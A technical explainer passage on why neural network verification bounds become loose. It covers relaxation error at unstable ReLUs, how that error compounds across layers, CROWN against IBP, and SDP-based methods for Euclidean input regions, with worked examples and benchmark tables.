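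The first of these numbers roughly matches the theory. Batch normalization holds the signals at a constant size, so the growth factors should resemble those for Kaiming weights, which multiply to about 7 million between the first and last hidden layers. The difference between the two initializations is harder to explain, since batch normalization divides out the initial scale of the weights. It probably arises during the first epoch, because a training step of a given size changes small weights proportionally more.

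### Layer normalization and the limit on width

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, mostly use layer normalization instead. It takes a vector of d entries, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each normalized entry z_k by a learned number γ_k and adds a learned number β_k. The mean and standard deviation come from the current input, even after training, so the operation is not affine and a verifier has to approximate it.

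Layer normalization can greatly amplify small changes when the entries of its input are nearly equal, because it divides by their standard deviation, which is then tiny. *Exact Attention Sensitivity and the Geometry of Transformer Stability* (2026) bounds this amplification by the largest |γ_k| divided by √c, where c is a small constant that networks add to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With γ_k = 1 and the common choice c = 0.00001, the limit is about 316. A verifier that multiplies such limits across many layers gets a very large bound.

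The normalized entries also obey two equations, whatever the input: they add up to 0, and their squares add up to d (or slightly less because of the constant c). Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use these equations to limit the bound width. If one entry is z_k, the other d − 1 entries must add up to −z_k. Their squares then add up to at least z_k²/(d − 1), which they reach when all of these entries are equal. So z_k² + z_k²/(d − 1) can be at most d, and therefore |z_k| ≤ √(d − 1). After the multiplication by γ_k, the bound width is at most

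2|γ_k|√(d − 1).

This limit does not depend on the perturbation radius, the number of layers or the looseness of earlier bounds. It applies only to a verifier that uses the two equations, and only at the outputs of layer normalization. Bounds elsewhere in a transformer block can be wider.

Zhang and colleagues tested the effect on a small two-layer transformer with d = 8. They represented sets by polynomials in variables between −1 and 1, and could add equations that those variables must satisfy. At a perturbation radius of 0.1, the average output width was 4,481 without such equations and 8.3 with equations for layer normalization. At a radius of 0.01, the width was 1.10 with or without them, because the bounds were already narrow enough that the equations had no effect.

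A bound can be loose even when its width is limited. This limit holds for every possible input to the network, so it doesn't depend on the region. The language model GPT-2 uses vectors with 768 entries, for which the limit is about 55 when γ_k = 1, although normalized entries typically have a size of about 1. If an entry's true range over a small region has width 0.1, a bound as wide as the limit has a tightness of about 0.002. That tightness would be even lower for a smaller region, because the true range would shrink while the limit stayed the same.

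Zhang and colleagues measured bounds whose width barely changed with the size of the input region. When they increased the perturbation radius from 0.01 to 0.1 on a transformer with d = 128, the average output width of their method rose only from 233.1 to 234.3, and the IBP width stayed at 1,141.6. Their bounds were about five times narrower than IBP's at both radii.

Limiting the width at each layer did not keep proofs working in deeper networks either. Zhang and colleagues tried to prove that the input a transformer attends to most stays the same throughout the region. On a four-layer transformer with a radius of 0.005, their method, applied block by block, proved this in 12.5% of cases at the third layer and in none at the fourth. A search for counterexamples had found none in 95% of cases at the third layer and 80% at the fourth, so most of the claims were probably true. They attribute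 the failure to accumulated wrapping error.

Approximating all the earlier layers together with a single linear function of the input raised the figures to 95% and 85%, because it preserves correlations that the block-by-block method loses. However, this joint method is not strictly sound, because its error allowance comes from 30 sampled points and a safety factor. At the fourth layer it certified 34 of 40 cases, but the search had found counterexamples in 8 of the 40, so at least two of the certificates must be false.

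## Relaxation error at unstable neurons and how it builds up over layers

Back-substitution gives exact bounds for the rotation network because every ReLU in it is stable. For an unstable ReLU, the verifier has to enclose the bent graph between straight lines, and the area between them contains outputs that the neuron never produces. This relaxation error affects back-substitution too, and it grows from layer to layer because the lines in each layer depend on bounds already loosened by relaxation in earlier layers.

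### The gap at a single neuron

The usual upper line touches the graph of the ReLU at both ends of the interval, z = l and z = u, and lies above it in between. The distance is largest at the bend, z = 0, where the ReLU outputs 0 and the line has height

−lu/(u − l).

This gap is 1/2 for the interval [−1, 1] and 100/20 = 5 for [−10, 10], so scaling both endpoints by ten makes the gap ten times as large.

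The position of zero within the interval matters too. The gap is 0.91 for [−1, 10] but only 0.1 for [−0.1, 10]. It always lies between half the length of the interval's shorter side and the whole of that length, so a neuron that is only just unstable adds little error. For an interval with centre c and radius r, the gap is

(r² − c²)/(2r).

If an unstable neuron's interval widens by a small amount on each side, the gap grows by between half and all of that amount.

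Fast-Lin's lower line is parallel to the upper one and passes through the origin, so the vertical distance between them equals the gap everywhere. At z = l the lower line equals minus the gap, although a ReLU never outputs a negative number. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, proves that parallel lines still give an exact upper bound on each neuron in a single ReLU layer, so all of the error is in the lower bound. For a neuron with pre-activations in [−1, 1], Fast-Lin gives output bounds of [−0.5, 1], while IBP gives the exact bounds, [0, 1].

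In the two-neuron example of Zhou and colleagues, the gap is 1.83 for z₁, whose interval is [−2, 22], and 3.61 for z₂, whose interval is [−13, 5]. The gap is larger for z₂, even though its interval is narrower, because zero is closer to the middle of that interval.

### How looser bounds create more error

Wider pre-activation bounds make more neurons unstable, because more intervals contain zero, and they enlarge the relaxation gap at each unstable neuron. Both effects increase the error and loosen the input bounds of the next layer, which widens that layer's pre-activation bounds.

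A rough calculation shows how strong this feedback can be. Suppose a layer has 500 neurons whose pre-activation intervals all have radius r and whose centres follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The next layer has Kaiming weights, which keep the spread of the centres the same across layers. With parallel lines, each neuron in the next layer receives all 500 gaps, each multiplied by the absolute value of a weight. This increases the neuron's radius by an average of √(500/π) ≈ 12.6 times the average gap, on top of the radius that the sloping lines carry over from the input.

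| Radius r | Unstable neurons | Average gap (stable neurons count as 0) | Radius added in the next layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8% | 0.0027 | 0.03 |
| 0.2 | 16% | 0.011 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 38% | 0.065 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.24 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 95% | 0.77 | 9.7 |

Doubling the radius from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles both the number of unstable neurons and their typical gap, so the radius added by the relaxation quadruples. At a radius of about 0.3, the relaxation adds as much as the radius itself. Above that, the error from a single layer is enough to make the next layer's bounds wider than its own, so the bounds keep widening from layer to layer.

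Once nearly every neuron is unstable, the average gap approaches r/2 and each layer multiplies the radius by at least 6.3. IBP multiplies it by 12.6 on the same network, so back-substitution has lost much of its advantage. Both factors rise with the square root of the layer's width.

Experiments with tighter hidden-layer bounds suggest that the feedback also matters in trained networks. In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) ran Marabou, a verifier that splits unstable neurons into separate cases and uses DeepPoly bounds to limit the number of cases. They tested it on 100 images of handwritten digits at a perturbation radius of 0.02, allowing about four hours per verification question. Marabou settled 97 questions for a network with five layers of 100 neurons, but only 33 for one with eight layers. Both networks used leaky ReLUs, which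 have a small positive slope for negative inputs instead of being flat there.

The two networks have different trained weights, so depth may not explain the whole drop. Shmuel and Katz then tightened the starting bounds with constraints that link a few selected neurons, and left the rest of the procedure unchanged. With these bounds, Marabou settled 100 questions for the smaller network and 98 for the larger one. Tighter starting bounds therefore reversed almost all of the drop on the eight-layer network.

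Verifiers that divide a problem into many subproblems could recompute every hidden bound for each one, but this takes too long. For one network with three hidden layers, Zhou and colleagues put the time at about 10 seconds per subproblem. Existing verifiers therefore usually compute hidden-layer bounds once, at the start, and spend the remaining effort on the final layer. Any looseness in those initial bounds stays in the relaxation lines throughout the search.

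Zhou and colleagues developed ways to tighten the hidden bounds during the search that take less computation. On lsnc, a benchmark from a verification competition, the standard method needed 142 million subproblems. Shrinking the input box of each subproblem, which tightens the hidden bounds indirectly, reduced this number by 35% to 53%, depending on the order of the steps. A version that also tightens the bounds of unstable neurons directly reduced it by 96%, to 5.3 million. On two other benchmarks, the same version reduced the number of subproblems by 79% and 52%.

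### How many neurons are unstable

The share of unstable neurons varies enormously between networks. For the first hidden layer of an untrained network, it follows from a formula in Tang's analysis. Suppose the inputs are independent standard normal numbers and a neuron has weights w and no bias. The centre of its pre-activation interval then has standard deviation ‖w‖₂, the ordinary length of w, and the interval has radius ε‖w‖₁. Dividing the radius by the standard deviation gives

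r = ε‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂,

and the neuron is unstable with the probability that a standard normal number lies between −r and r.

With n inputs and random normal weights, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ is about √(2n/π). An image of 28 × 28 pixels has 784 inputs, so the ratio is about 22. About 18% of the first layer's neurons are unstable at a perturbation radius of 0.01, and about 97% are at 0.1. With four times as many inputs, the share at radius 0.01 would rise to about 35%. Real pixels are neither independent nor normally distributed, so these numbers only indicate the trend.

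Deeper layers start with wider intervals, so they usually have a higher share of unstable neurons in an untrained network. Shi and colleagues report that almost all neurons are unstable at the start of IBP training. As training continues, most of them become stable.

In *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Lyu, Guo and colleagues measured neuron stability layer by layer at a perturbation radius of 2/255, or two steps on a pixel's scale of 256 brightness levels. They found that more than 95% of the neurons were unstable in a normally trained network, while most were permanently off in a network trained with IBP to classify small color photographs.

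In the network for which Zhou and colleagues give the 10-second estimate, the share of unstable neurons falls in between, at 13% to 26%. Its hidden layers have 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, of which 800 to 1,600 are unstable.

These numbers are hard to compare because they depend on the network, the perturbation radius and the method used to compute the bounds. A looser method counts more neurons as unstable on the same network, as IBP would on the rotation network with smaller biases. A figure of 95% therefore applies to one network, radius and bounding method, and some of the neurons it includes may never switch.

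If 1% of the neurons in a 100,000-neuron network are unstable, 1,000 neurons each have a relaxation gap that later layers can enlarge. Training methods can lower this number further, which also leaves fewer cases for an exact verifier to split.

### Tang's error bound

Tang gives a formula for the total error when back-substitution uses parallel lines. Let g_j be the gap at neuron j, with g_j = 0 if the neuron is stable. Let a_j be the coefficient on that neuron's output when back-substitution reaches its layer. The error in the final lower or upper bound is then at most

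Σ |a_j| g_j,

where the sum runs over all neurons in all hidden layers.

The formula holds because the two lines around a ReLU have the same slope. Whether the verifier replaces a neuron's output with its upper or its lower line, it passes the same coefficients back to the previous layer. Only the constant term changes, by |a_j| g_j for neuron j. The verifier ends with a lower and an upper linear function of the input that have identical coefficients and differ by the sum of these amounts. The network's true output lies between the two functions, so neither bound can be off by more than that sum.

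In the two-neuron example, the coefficients are 1 and −1, so the sum is 1.83 + 3.61 = 5.44. The actual errors are smaller. The lower bound of 0.75 is 2.25 below the true minimum of 3, and the upper bound of 26.03 is 1.03 above the true maximum of 25.

Depth affects both the coefficients and the gaps in the sum. Back-substitution passes through all later layers before reaching an early neuron, so that neuron's coefficient contains products of those layers' weights. Late neurons have simpler coefficients but often much larger gaps, because their pre-activation bounds already include the errors from earlier layers. Width adds more terms to the sum. None of these terms is negative, so they cannot cancel the way contributions from different paths through a linear network can.

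Tang then asks what happens to an error in the first layer as it travels through the network. The analysis uses a special network with d neurons in every layer, no biases and equal weights of 1/dᵖ. The verifier takes its pre-activation bounds from IBP. From the second layer on, every input and every weight is nonnegative, so all ReLUs are stable and only the first layer causes relaxation error. Each later layer adds up d equal errors and multiplies the result by 1/dᵖ, which changes the error by a factor of

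d^(1−p).

If p is greater than 1, the error after m layers is at most (ε/2)·d^(m(1−p)), so it approaches zero as the network gets deeper. If p is less than 1 and ε is greater than 1/√d, the average error over random inputs grows without limit. For d = 100, weights of 0.001 shrink the error tenfold per layer, weights of 0.01 leave it unchanged, and weights of 0.1 enlarge it tenfold.

Tang calls this a phase transition, but it concerns only the absolute size of the error. The network's true output changes by the same factor as the error in each layer, so the error remains the same fraction of the output range at any depth. In a network with both positive and negative weights, the error grows relative to the output. Kaiming weights keep the signal at a constant size because many contributions cancel, while the gaps add up without cancelling.

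### A network that returns its input

A small example shows how quickly relaxation error can build up, even when the network does nothing. Each block of this network takes a number s and computes

ReLU(s) − ReLU(−s).

If s is positive, the first term is s and the second is 0. If s is negative, the first term is 0 and the second contributes −(−s) = s. The block therefore always returns s. Splitting a number into positive and negative parts is a simple way to carry a signed value through a ReLU layer. An input between −1 and 1 therefore gives an output between −1 and 1 after any number of blocks.

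Both neurons in the first block have pre-activations in [−1, 1], so both are unstable with a gap of 1/2. The parallel lines are

- ReLU(s) ≤ (s + 1)/2
- ReLU(−s) ≥ −s/2

Subtracting the second from the first gives an upper bound of s + 1/2 on the block's output, and by symmetry the lower bound is s − 1/2. Back-substitution recovers the term s, but the gaps add 1/2 on each side. The output bounds are [−1.5, 1.5].

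In the second block, the verifier therefore draws its lines for the interval [−1.5, 1.5], where the gap is 0.75. The upper bound on the second block's output is s + 0.5 + 0.75, which reaches 2.25 at s = 1. In general, each block adds r/2 to the radius r of its input bounds, which multiplies the radius by 1.5. After ten blocks the radius is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, although the true radius is still 1.

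The choice of lower line makes a large difference. If all neurons in this network use the lower line αz with the same slope α, the output of the first block is at most

(s + 1)/2 + αs,

which equals 1 + α at s = 1. The same calculation applies to every later block, so the radius after k blocks is (1 + α)ᵏ. The parallel lines are the case α = 1/2. A slope of 1 gives 2ᵏ, or 1,024 after ten blocks, and a slope of 0 gives the exact answer.

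Plain IBP is also exact. If s lies between −r and r, IBP assigns both ReLU outputs the interval [0, r] and their difference the interval [−r, r]. IBP does not account for the two neurons never being on together, but its upper bound is still reached at s = r, where the first neuron is at its maximum and the second at its minimum. The parallel lines, by contrast, allow the second ReLU to output −r/2 at this point.

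The example also separates the relaxation error from the feedback through the hidden-layer bounds. If the verifier takes the hidden bounds from IBP, they stay at [−1, 1] and every gap stays at 1/2. With parallel lines, each block then adds 1/2 to the output radius instead of multiplying it by 1.5.

| Lower line | Source of hidden-layer bounds | Radius after k blocks | After 10 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
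| Plain IBP, no sloping lines | IBP | 1 | 1 |
| Slope 0 | Back-substitution | 1 | 1 |
| Slope 1/2 (parallel) | IBP | 1 + k/2 | 6 |
| Slope 1/2 (parallel) | Back-substitution | 1.5ᵏ | 58 |
| Slope 1 | IBP | 2 × 1.5ᵏ − 1 | 114 |
| Slope 1 | Back-substitution | 2ᵏ | 1,024 |

With parallel lines, the feedback turns steady growth into exponential growth. With a slope of 1, growth is exponential with or without the feedback, because the coefficient on s also grows by a factor of 1.5 per block. Tang's formula applies to the row with parallel lines and bounds from back-substitution. The weighted gaps over ten blocks sum to about 113, twice the actual error of about 57, because the network's output lies halfway between the two linear functions.

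In this example, CROWN's default rule gives the worst of these slopes. For each unstable neuron, it uses slope 1 if u is at least |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimizes the area between the two lines. On [−1, 1], both slopes give the same area, and the rule uses slope 1.

The result does not depend on this tie. If the input box is [−1, 0.9], the rule assigns slope 1 to one neuron in each block and slope 0 to the other. Each block then doubles one end of the interval and leaves the other fixed, alternating between the two ends. After ten blocks, the computed bounds are [−32, 28.8].

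### When more back-substitution gives a worse bound

Replacing intervals with linear functions of earlier layers preserves correlations, but Tang proves that going back through more layers does not always improve a bound. In the network with equal weights, back-substitution from the output to the second layer is exact because all ReLUs on the way are stable and IBP's intervals at the second layer are exact. Continuing to the input adds the relaxation error of the first layer's unstable neurons. For p less than 1, a deep enough network makes the resulting bound worse by any chosen amount.

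The identity network behaves the same way with parallel lines and hidden bounds from IBP. The radius is 1 if the verifier stops immediately and uses the last interval, 1.5 if it goes back through one block, 2 through two blocks, and 6 through all ten. The intervals lose no correlations in this network, so going back through each extra block only adds relaxation error. In the rotation network, all the ReLUs are stable, so they add no relaxation error, but every interval used along the way loses correlations.

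A verifier can avoid the worst outcomes by computing both IBP and linear relaxation bounds at every hidden layer and keeping the tighter lower and upper bound for each neuron. Tang includes this step in a general algorithm that combines the two methods. The step adds little computation because IBP is fast, and it keeps all bounds exact on the identity network.

### Why CROWN can be looser than IBP

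CROWN usually gives much tighter bounds than IBP. Salman and colleagues note that CROWN and DeepPoly achieve better verification results than methods restricted to parallel lines. On networks trained with IBP, however, IBP can give tighter bounds than CROWN. The researchers who introduced CROWN-IBP, a training method that combines the two kinds of bounds, observed that CROWN often gives very loose bounds on such networks.

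Lyu and colleagues traced the problem to the choice of lower lines. They tested several methods on a convolutional network trained with IBP on CIFAR-10. Full CROWN needed more than 12 gigabytes of GPU memory, or about half an hour per image on a CPU, so they used three versions that need less memory and time. Linear bound propagation (LBP) moves forward through the network and bounds each neuron above and below by linear functions of the input. CROWN-IBP and CROWN-LBP take their hidden-layer bounds from IBP and LBP respectively, then use full back-substitution for the output.

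The table gives the average lower bound on the margin between the correct class and the others at a perturbation radius of 8/255. Higher values are better.

| Method | CROWN's default lines | "Tight" lines |
|---|---|---|
| IBP | 2.125 | 2.125 |
| CROWN-IBP | −12.0 | 2.152 |
| LBP | −245,860 | 2.128 |
| CROWN-LBP | −151,630 | 2.152 |

With the default lines, the share of images without a proof rose from 70% under IBP to 86% under CROWN-IBP and to practically 100% under the other two methods. Comparing CROWN-IBP with CROWN-LBP directly measures the feedback loop. Both compute the final bound the same way, but using LBP for the hidden layers lowered its average from −12 to about −150,000.

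The "tight" lines combine the usual upper line with a lower line of slope 0 for every unstable neuron. Lyu and colleagues prove that CROWN, LBP and the two combined methods are never looser than IBP when they use these lines. CROWN is the tightest of them, followed by CROWN-LBP.

The proof uses the fact that IBP is a special case of CROWN that bounds each neuron with two horizontal lines, at the lowest and highest values of the ReLU on the interval. Replacing a line with one that is at least as close to the graph everywhere on the interval never loosens CROWN's final bounds. The usual upper line is nowhere above IBP's upper line at u, and a lower line of slope 0 is the same as IBP's lower line at 0. A lower line with a positive slope falls below IBP's line when z is negative, so the guarantee does not apply to it.

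This explains why CROWN can give looser bounds than IBP, but not why this happens mainly in networks trained with IBP. Lyu and colleagues point out that IBP training adjusts the weights to give good bounds with horizontal lines. It does not penalize the error from sloping lines. The identity network is an extreme case, with exact interval bounds but large errors from sloping lower lines.

In the experiment, the tight lines raised the average margin bound only slightly over IBP, from 2.125 to 2.152. Most neurons in the network are permanently off, and all the methods treat such neurons identically. On a normally trained network, where most neurons are unstable, CROWN and LBP were several orders of magnitude tighter than IBP.

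Slope 0 is not always the best choice either. On a normally trained classifier of handwritten digits, Lyu and colleagues found that CROWN's default rule usually gave tighter bounds than the tight lines. In the two-neuron example, slope 0 does worse because the interval for z₁ is [−2, 22]. The ReLU returns its input unchanged over most of that range, so a line of slope 1 follows it closely. With that slope, CROWN proves that the score difference d is at least 0.83. With slope 0, the lower line ignores how z₁ depends on the input, and the bound falls to −1, the same as IBP's.

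A verifier can also search for good slopes, as Shmuel and Katz do in one step of their method. A search can avoid the failures on the identity network while keeping the advantage of sloping lines elsewhere. Some error remains even with the best slopes, since the upper line still leaves a gap at every unstable neuron. In the two-neuron example, no slope for z₁ gives a lower bound above 0.83, while the true minimum is 3.

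## Badly fitting shapes: the extra looseness for Euclidean input regions

Lost correlations and relaxation error both occur even when the input region is a box. A Euclidean ball adds a third source of looseness, because a verifier that keeps one interval per neuron encloses round sets in boxes. The ball of radius ε contains every input whose straight-line distance from x₀ is at most ε. A single pixel can change by as much as ε if the others stay fixed, but if all pixels change by the same amount, that amount must be small.

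Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *SDP-CROWN* that back-substitution works well for boxes but surprisingly badly for Euclidean balls. This matters in practice because, for example, researchers often model changes in an image's content as Euclidean changes to the internal representation from which a generator network produces the image.

### The corners of the box

The smallest box around an n-dimensional ball of radius ε extends ε from the centre in each direction along every coordinate, so its corners lie at distance √n·ε from the centre. In two dimensions this is about 1.41ε. For an image of 28 × 28 pixels, n = 784 and the corners are 28 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

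Back-substitution avoids part of this problem because it can take its final minimum over the ball itself, which makes the intervals for the first layer's neurons exact. But the lines that bound the ReLUs reintroduce the box. Each line is valid on its own neuron's interval, so together they hold for every combination of values from those intervals, including corners that no input reaches.

Suppose a layer passes 784 inputs unchanged to 784 ReLUs, the input region is the ball of radius 1 around zero, and we want an upper bound on the sum of the outputs. The true maximum is 28, which occurs when every input equals 1/28. IBP gives 784. The usual upper line on [−1, 1] is ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1/2, and adding up 784 of these gives

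sum of outputs ≤ ½(z₁ + … + z₇₈₄) + 392.

Over the ball the first term is at most 14, so the bound is 406.

Most of the constant 392 is unnecessary. For every z, ReLU(z) − z/2 equals |z|/2, so the constant only has to be as large as the maximum of ½∑|zᵢ|. That maximum is 392 over the box but 14 over the ball, which is smaller by a factor of √784 = 28. With 14 as the constant, the bound becomes 14 + 14 = 28, the true maximum.

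Chiu and colleagues prove the general version for one ReLU layer and a ball centred at zero. Both constants depend on a vector with one coefficient per neuron. The constant for the box is ε times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, and the constant for the ball is ε times the vector's Euclidean length. The two are equal if only one coefficient is nonzero and differ by a factor of √n if all n have the same absolute value. A verifier can therefore reduce the constant by at most a factor of √n. The finished bound improves by a smaller factor, which is 406/28 = 14.5 in the example.

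### Bounding neurons jointly

Semidefinite programming (SDP), a form of convex optimization over matrices, can represent round sets. In *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) rewrite z = ReLU(x) as three equivalent conditions, z ≥ 0, z ≥ x and z(z − x) = 0. Their relaxation treats every product of two variables as a new variable and collects the products in one matrix, which must have no negative eigenvalues. This requirement links the neurons, so they cannot take their extreme values independently.

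The links also help with box-shaped inputs, since the values in a hidden layer rarely fill a box. For example, if z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), with both inputs between −1 and 1, the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2, but the triangle relaxation gives 3 and the SDP gives about 2.41. For a random network with d inputs, m hidden neurons and all weights 1 or −1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the triangle bound is at least md/2, while the SDP bound is very likely at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m = d, the ratio of the triangle bound to the SDP bound therefore grows at least in proportion to √d.

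They also tested a network with three hidden layers, trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits, at a box radius of 0.1. The triangle relaxation, with hidden bounds from IBP, proved robustness for none of the 1,000 images. The SDP failed on only 18% of them, and an attack succeeded on 9%.

The SDP took about 25 minutes per image, and the running time of SDP methods grows roughly with the cube of the number of neurons. Chiu and colleagues consider them impractical above about 10,000 neurons. In *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, Zhang (2020) studied a closely related attack problem with Euclidean distances and found that the SDP is exact for one hidden layer under mild conditions, but usually loose for several. The SDP in effect replaces each number in the network with a vector, and it is exact only if all these vectors lie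 on a single line.

### SDP-CROWN

SDP-CROWN uses the SDP to improve back-substitution without solving a large matrix problem. It keeps the slopes of the usual bounding lines and recomputes only the constant term, so that the combined bound for a layer is valid on a ball instead of a box. This adds one adjustable number per layer, whereas a full SDP has about n² such numbers for a layer of n neurons.

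The method needs a ball around the values in each hidden layer. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, and ReLU never increases distances. At each layer, a ball of radius ε times the product of the spectral norms up to and including that layer therefore contains all reachable pre-activations.

Chiu and colleagues tested the method on a CIFAR-10 network with about 65,000 neurons and 2.47 million parameters, using 200 images and a Euclidean radius of 8/255. They compared it with α-CROWN, which searches for good slopes, and with β-CROWN, which also splits unstable neurons into cases. BICCOS adds constraints to β-CROWN.

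| Method | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| α-CROWN | 2.5% | 47 s |
| β-CROWN | 5.0% | 289 s |
| BICCOS | 6.0% | 282 s |
| Product of Lipschitz constants | 47.5% | 1.2 s for the whole network |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% | 73 s |
| Upper limit from attacks | 72.5% | |

Splitting neurons into cases for almost five minutes per image gained only a few points over α-CROWN. Replacing the box gained 61.

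SDP-CROWN was not the best method on every network. On one with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, it certified 32.5% of images, while BICCOS certified 38%. A full SDP certified 53% out of a possible 54%, but took about 18 minutes per image. Enclosing each layer in a ball therefore still loses much of what the full SDP can prove.

### Why a product of Lipschitz constants did so well

The second-best method in the table, which is also the simplest, uses a Lipschitz constant. A network has Lipschitz constant L if its outputs never move more than L times as far as its input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the resulting guarantee that if the highest score leads the next by a margin m, no input change of Euclidean length up to m/(√2·L) can alter the answer. The product of the layers' spectral norms is a valid L. For the rotation network this product is exactly 1,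 although boxes grow 16-fold in the same network.

The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants is usually far too large. As *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks* (2022) explains, a layer's constant depends on the direction it stretches most, and successive layers need not stretch the same direction. If one layer doubles x₁ and halves x₂, and the next does the reverse, the product is 4 but the true constant is 1. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) adds that the product is a valid bound for any activation function that does not increase distances, so it does not use the fact that a ReLU's slope stays between 0 and 1.

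The product worked in this experiment because Chiu and colleagues had retrained all their networks to keep it small. They first trained each network normally, then trained a new one from scratch to match its outputs, with a penalty on the spectral norm. They wanted networks robust enough for a meaningful comparison. The product is 5.13 for the 65,000-neuron network and between 0.79 and 1.53 for the other eight.

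This training favours two of the methods in the table. The Lipschitz method uses the product directly, and SDP-CROWN uses it to set the size of its balls. It also reduces accuracy, as a comparison of networks with the same architecture but different training shows:

| Data and training | Accuracy | Product of spectral norms |
|---|---|---|
| Digits, small norms | 87.5% | 1.14 |
| Digits, normal | 98.5% | 1,132 |
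| CIFAR-10, small norms | 62% | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, normal | 80.5% | 325 |

By the formula of Brau and colleagues, the normally trained digit classifier would need a margin of about 240 to certify a radius of 0.15, while the classifier with small norms would need a margin of 0.24.

Networks can also satisfy the limit by design. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) built networks with one to two billion parameters and a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and certified them on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their method does not help with existing networks that were built or trained differently.

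### Geometric loss and functional loss

*Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (Chiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the looseness of these methods into two parts. Geometric loss arises when the set enclosing a layer's pre-activations is larger than the true set. Functional loss arises when the linear bound is not the best one for the enclosing set.

Suppose the pre-activations (z₁, z₂) fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (−0.5, −0.5), and we want an upper bound on ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂). The true maximum is 0.5, reached at (0.5, −0.5).

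Both intervals are [−1.5, 0.5], so the enclosing box has a corner at (0.5, 0.5), where the sum is 1. Any upper bound valid on the whole box must be at least 1 at that corner, which is geometric loss. The usual upper lines have slope 1/4 and a combined constant of 0.75. Their maximum over the box is exactly 1, so α-CROWN has no functional loss. Its final bound is slightly below 1 because it evaluates the lines over the disc.

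SDP-CROWN requires the bound to hold only on the disc, which reduces the constant to 0.625. But it still uses α-CROWN's slope of 1/4, which causes functional loss. A horizontal bound with constant 0.5 is also valid on the disc and is exact.

| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| IBP | 1.00 |
| α-CROWN (box, usual slope) | 0.85 |
| SDP-CROWN (disc, usual slope) | 0.73 |
| Disc, freely chosen slope | 0.50 |
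| True maximum | 0.50 |

If the disc were centred at zero, the inherited slope would add no looseness, as in the example with 784 inputs. Biases and ordinary inputs move most sets away from zero, so SDP-CROWN's bounds generally have both kinds of looseness.

### Tilted and flattened sets

A weight matrix turns a ball into an ellipsoid, which is usually tilted. SDP-CROWN can use ellipsoids instead of balls, but only ones whose axes are parallel to the coordinate axes. These fit badly when two neurons compute nearly the same thing. Take

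z₁ = x₁ + 0.1x₂ and z₂ = x₁ − 0.1x₂

over the disc of radius 1. The reachable points form a thin ellipse along the diagonal, with a half-length of 1.41 and a half-width of 0.14. The axis-parallel ellipse that SDP-CROWN draws around it is a circle of radius 1.41, ten times too wide across the diagonal. The difference z₁ − z₂ is really 0.2x₂, which never exceeds 0.2, but the circle allows it to reach 2. This is the dependency problem again, in a round shape.

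The factor of ten is the condition number (the largest stretch divided by the smallest) of the layer's weight matrix after rescaling the inputs and outputs by the sizes of the two ellipsoids. The 2026 paper by Chiu and colleagues shows that the axis-parallel ellipsoid is always too wide by this factor in the worst direction. In a layer with more neurons than inputs, the true set is flat in some directions and the factor is infinite. The first layer of their digit classifiers turns 784 pixels into 3,136 values, so the true set is flat in at least 2,352 directions, but the enclosing ellipsoid has some width in all of them.

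The new method, affine-image SDP-CROWN, describes the set as all points Wx + b with x in the previous layer's ellipsoid. This is exact for the first layer when the input region is a ball. In later layers, the error in the previous layer's ellipsoid still carries over. The method also chooses the slopes freely, which reduces functional loss.

The tilted set makes the computation harder, because a valid bound requires an upper limit on the largest eigenvalue of a matrix built from WᵀW. Enforcing this limit exactly would require solving a large SDP at every step. SDP-CROWN used a crude limit based on the spectral norm alone. The new method adds each row's diagonal entry to the absolute values of its other entries, and uses the largest of these row sums as the limit, since no eigenvalue can exceed it. Adjustable weights on the entries tighten this limit. Row sums suit convolutional layers, where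 most entries are zero because two inputs interact only if they appear in the same patch.

### Results without small Lipschitz constants

Chiu and colleagues tested the new method on five networks trained without any limit on their Lipschitz constants. The networks' products of spectral norms range from 325 to 1,132, and three of the networks were trained against attacks. The table gives the certified accuracy on each network and the new method's average time per image.

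| Network and radius | SDP-CROWN | BICCOS | Affine-image | Affine-image with case splitting | Limit from attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, normal, 0.15 | 42% | 30.5% | 69% (10 s) | 86.5% (27 s) | 98% |
| Digits, attack-trained, 0.25 | 33% | 3.5% | 90.5% (4 s) | 96.5% (7 s) | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10, normal, 8/255 | 34.5% | 25% | 51.5% (21 s) | 61.5% (40 s) | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, attack-trained, 32/255 | 9% | 13.5% | 39.5% (25 s) | 49% (49 s) | 63.5% |
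| CIFAR-10, attack-trained (second network), 32/255 | 14.5% | 13.5% | 37.5% (21 s) | 42% (43 s) | 53% |

The product of Lipschitz constants certified no images on any of the five networks. The new method gained 17 to 57.5 percentage points over the best earlier method for each network, or 27 to 63.5 with case splitting. SDP-CROWN took 7 to 8 seconds per image, so the new method was about three times slower on CIFAR-10 and took about the same time or less on digits. BICCOS averaged more than 100 seconds, with a limit of 150.

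On the 65,000-neuron network with small norms, where the balls already fit well, the gain was only 3 points, from 63.5% to 66.5%. Case splitting raised the figure to 70.5%, close to the limit of 72.5%.

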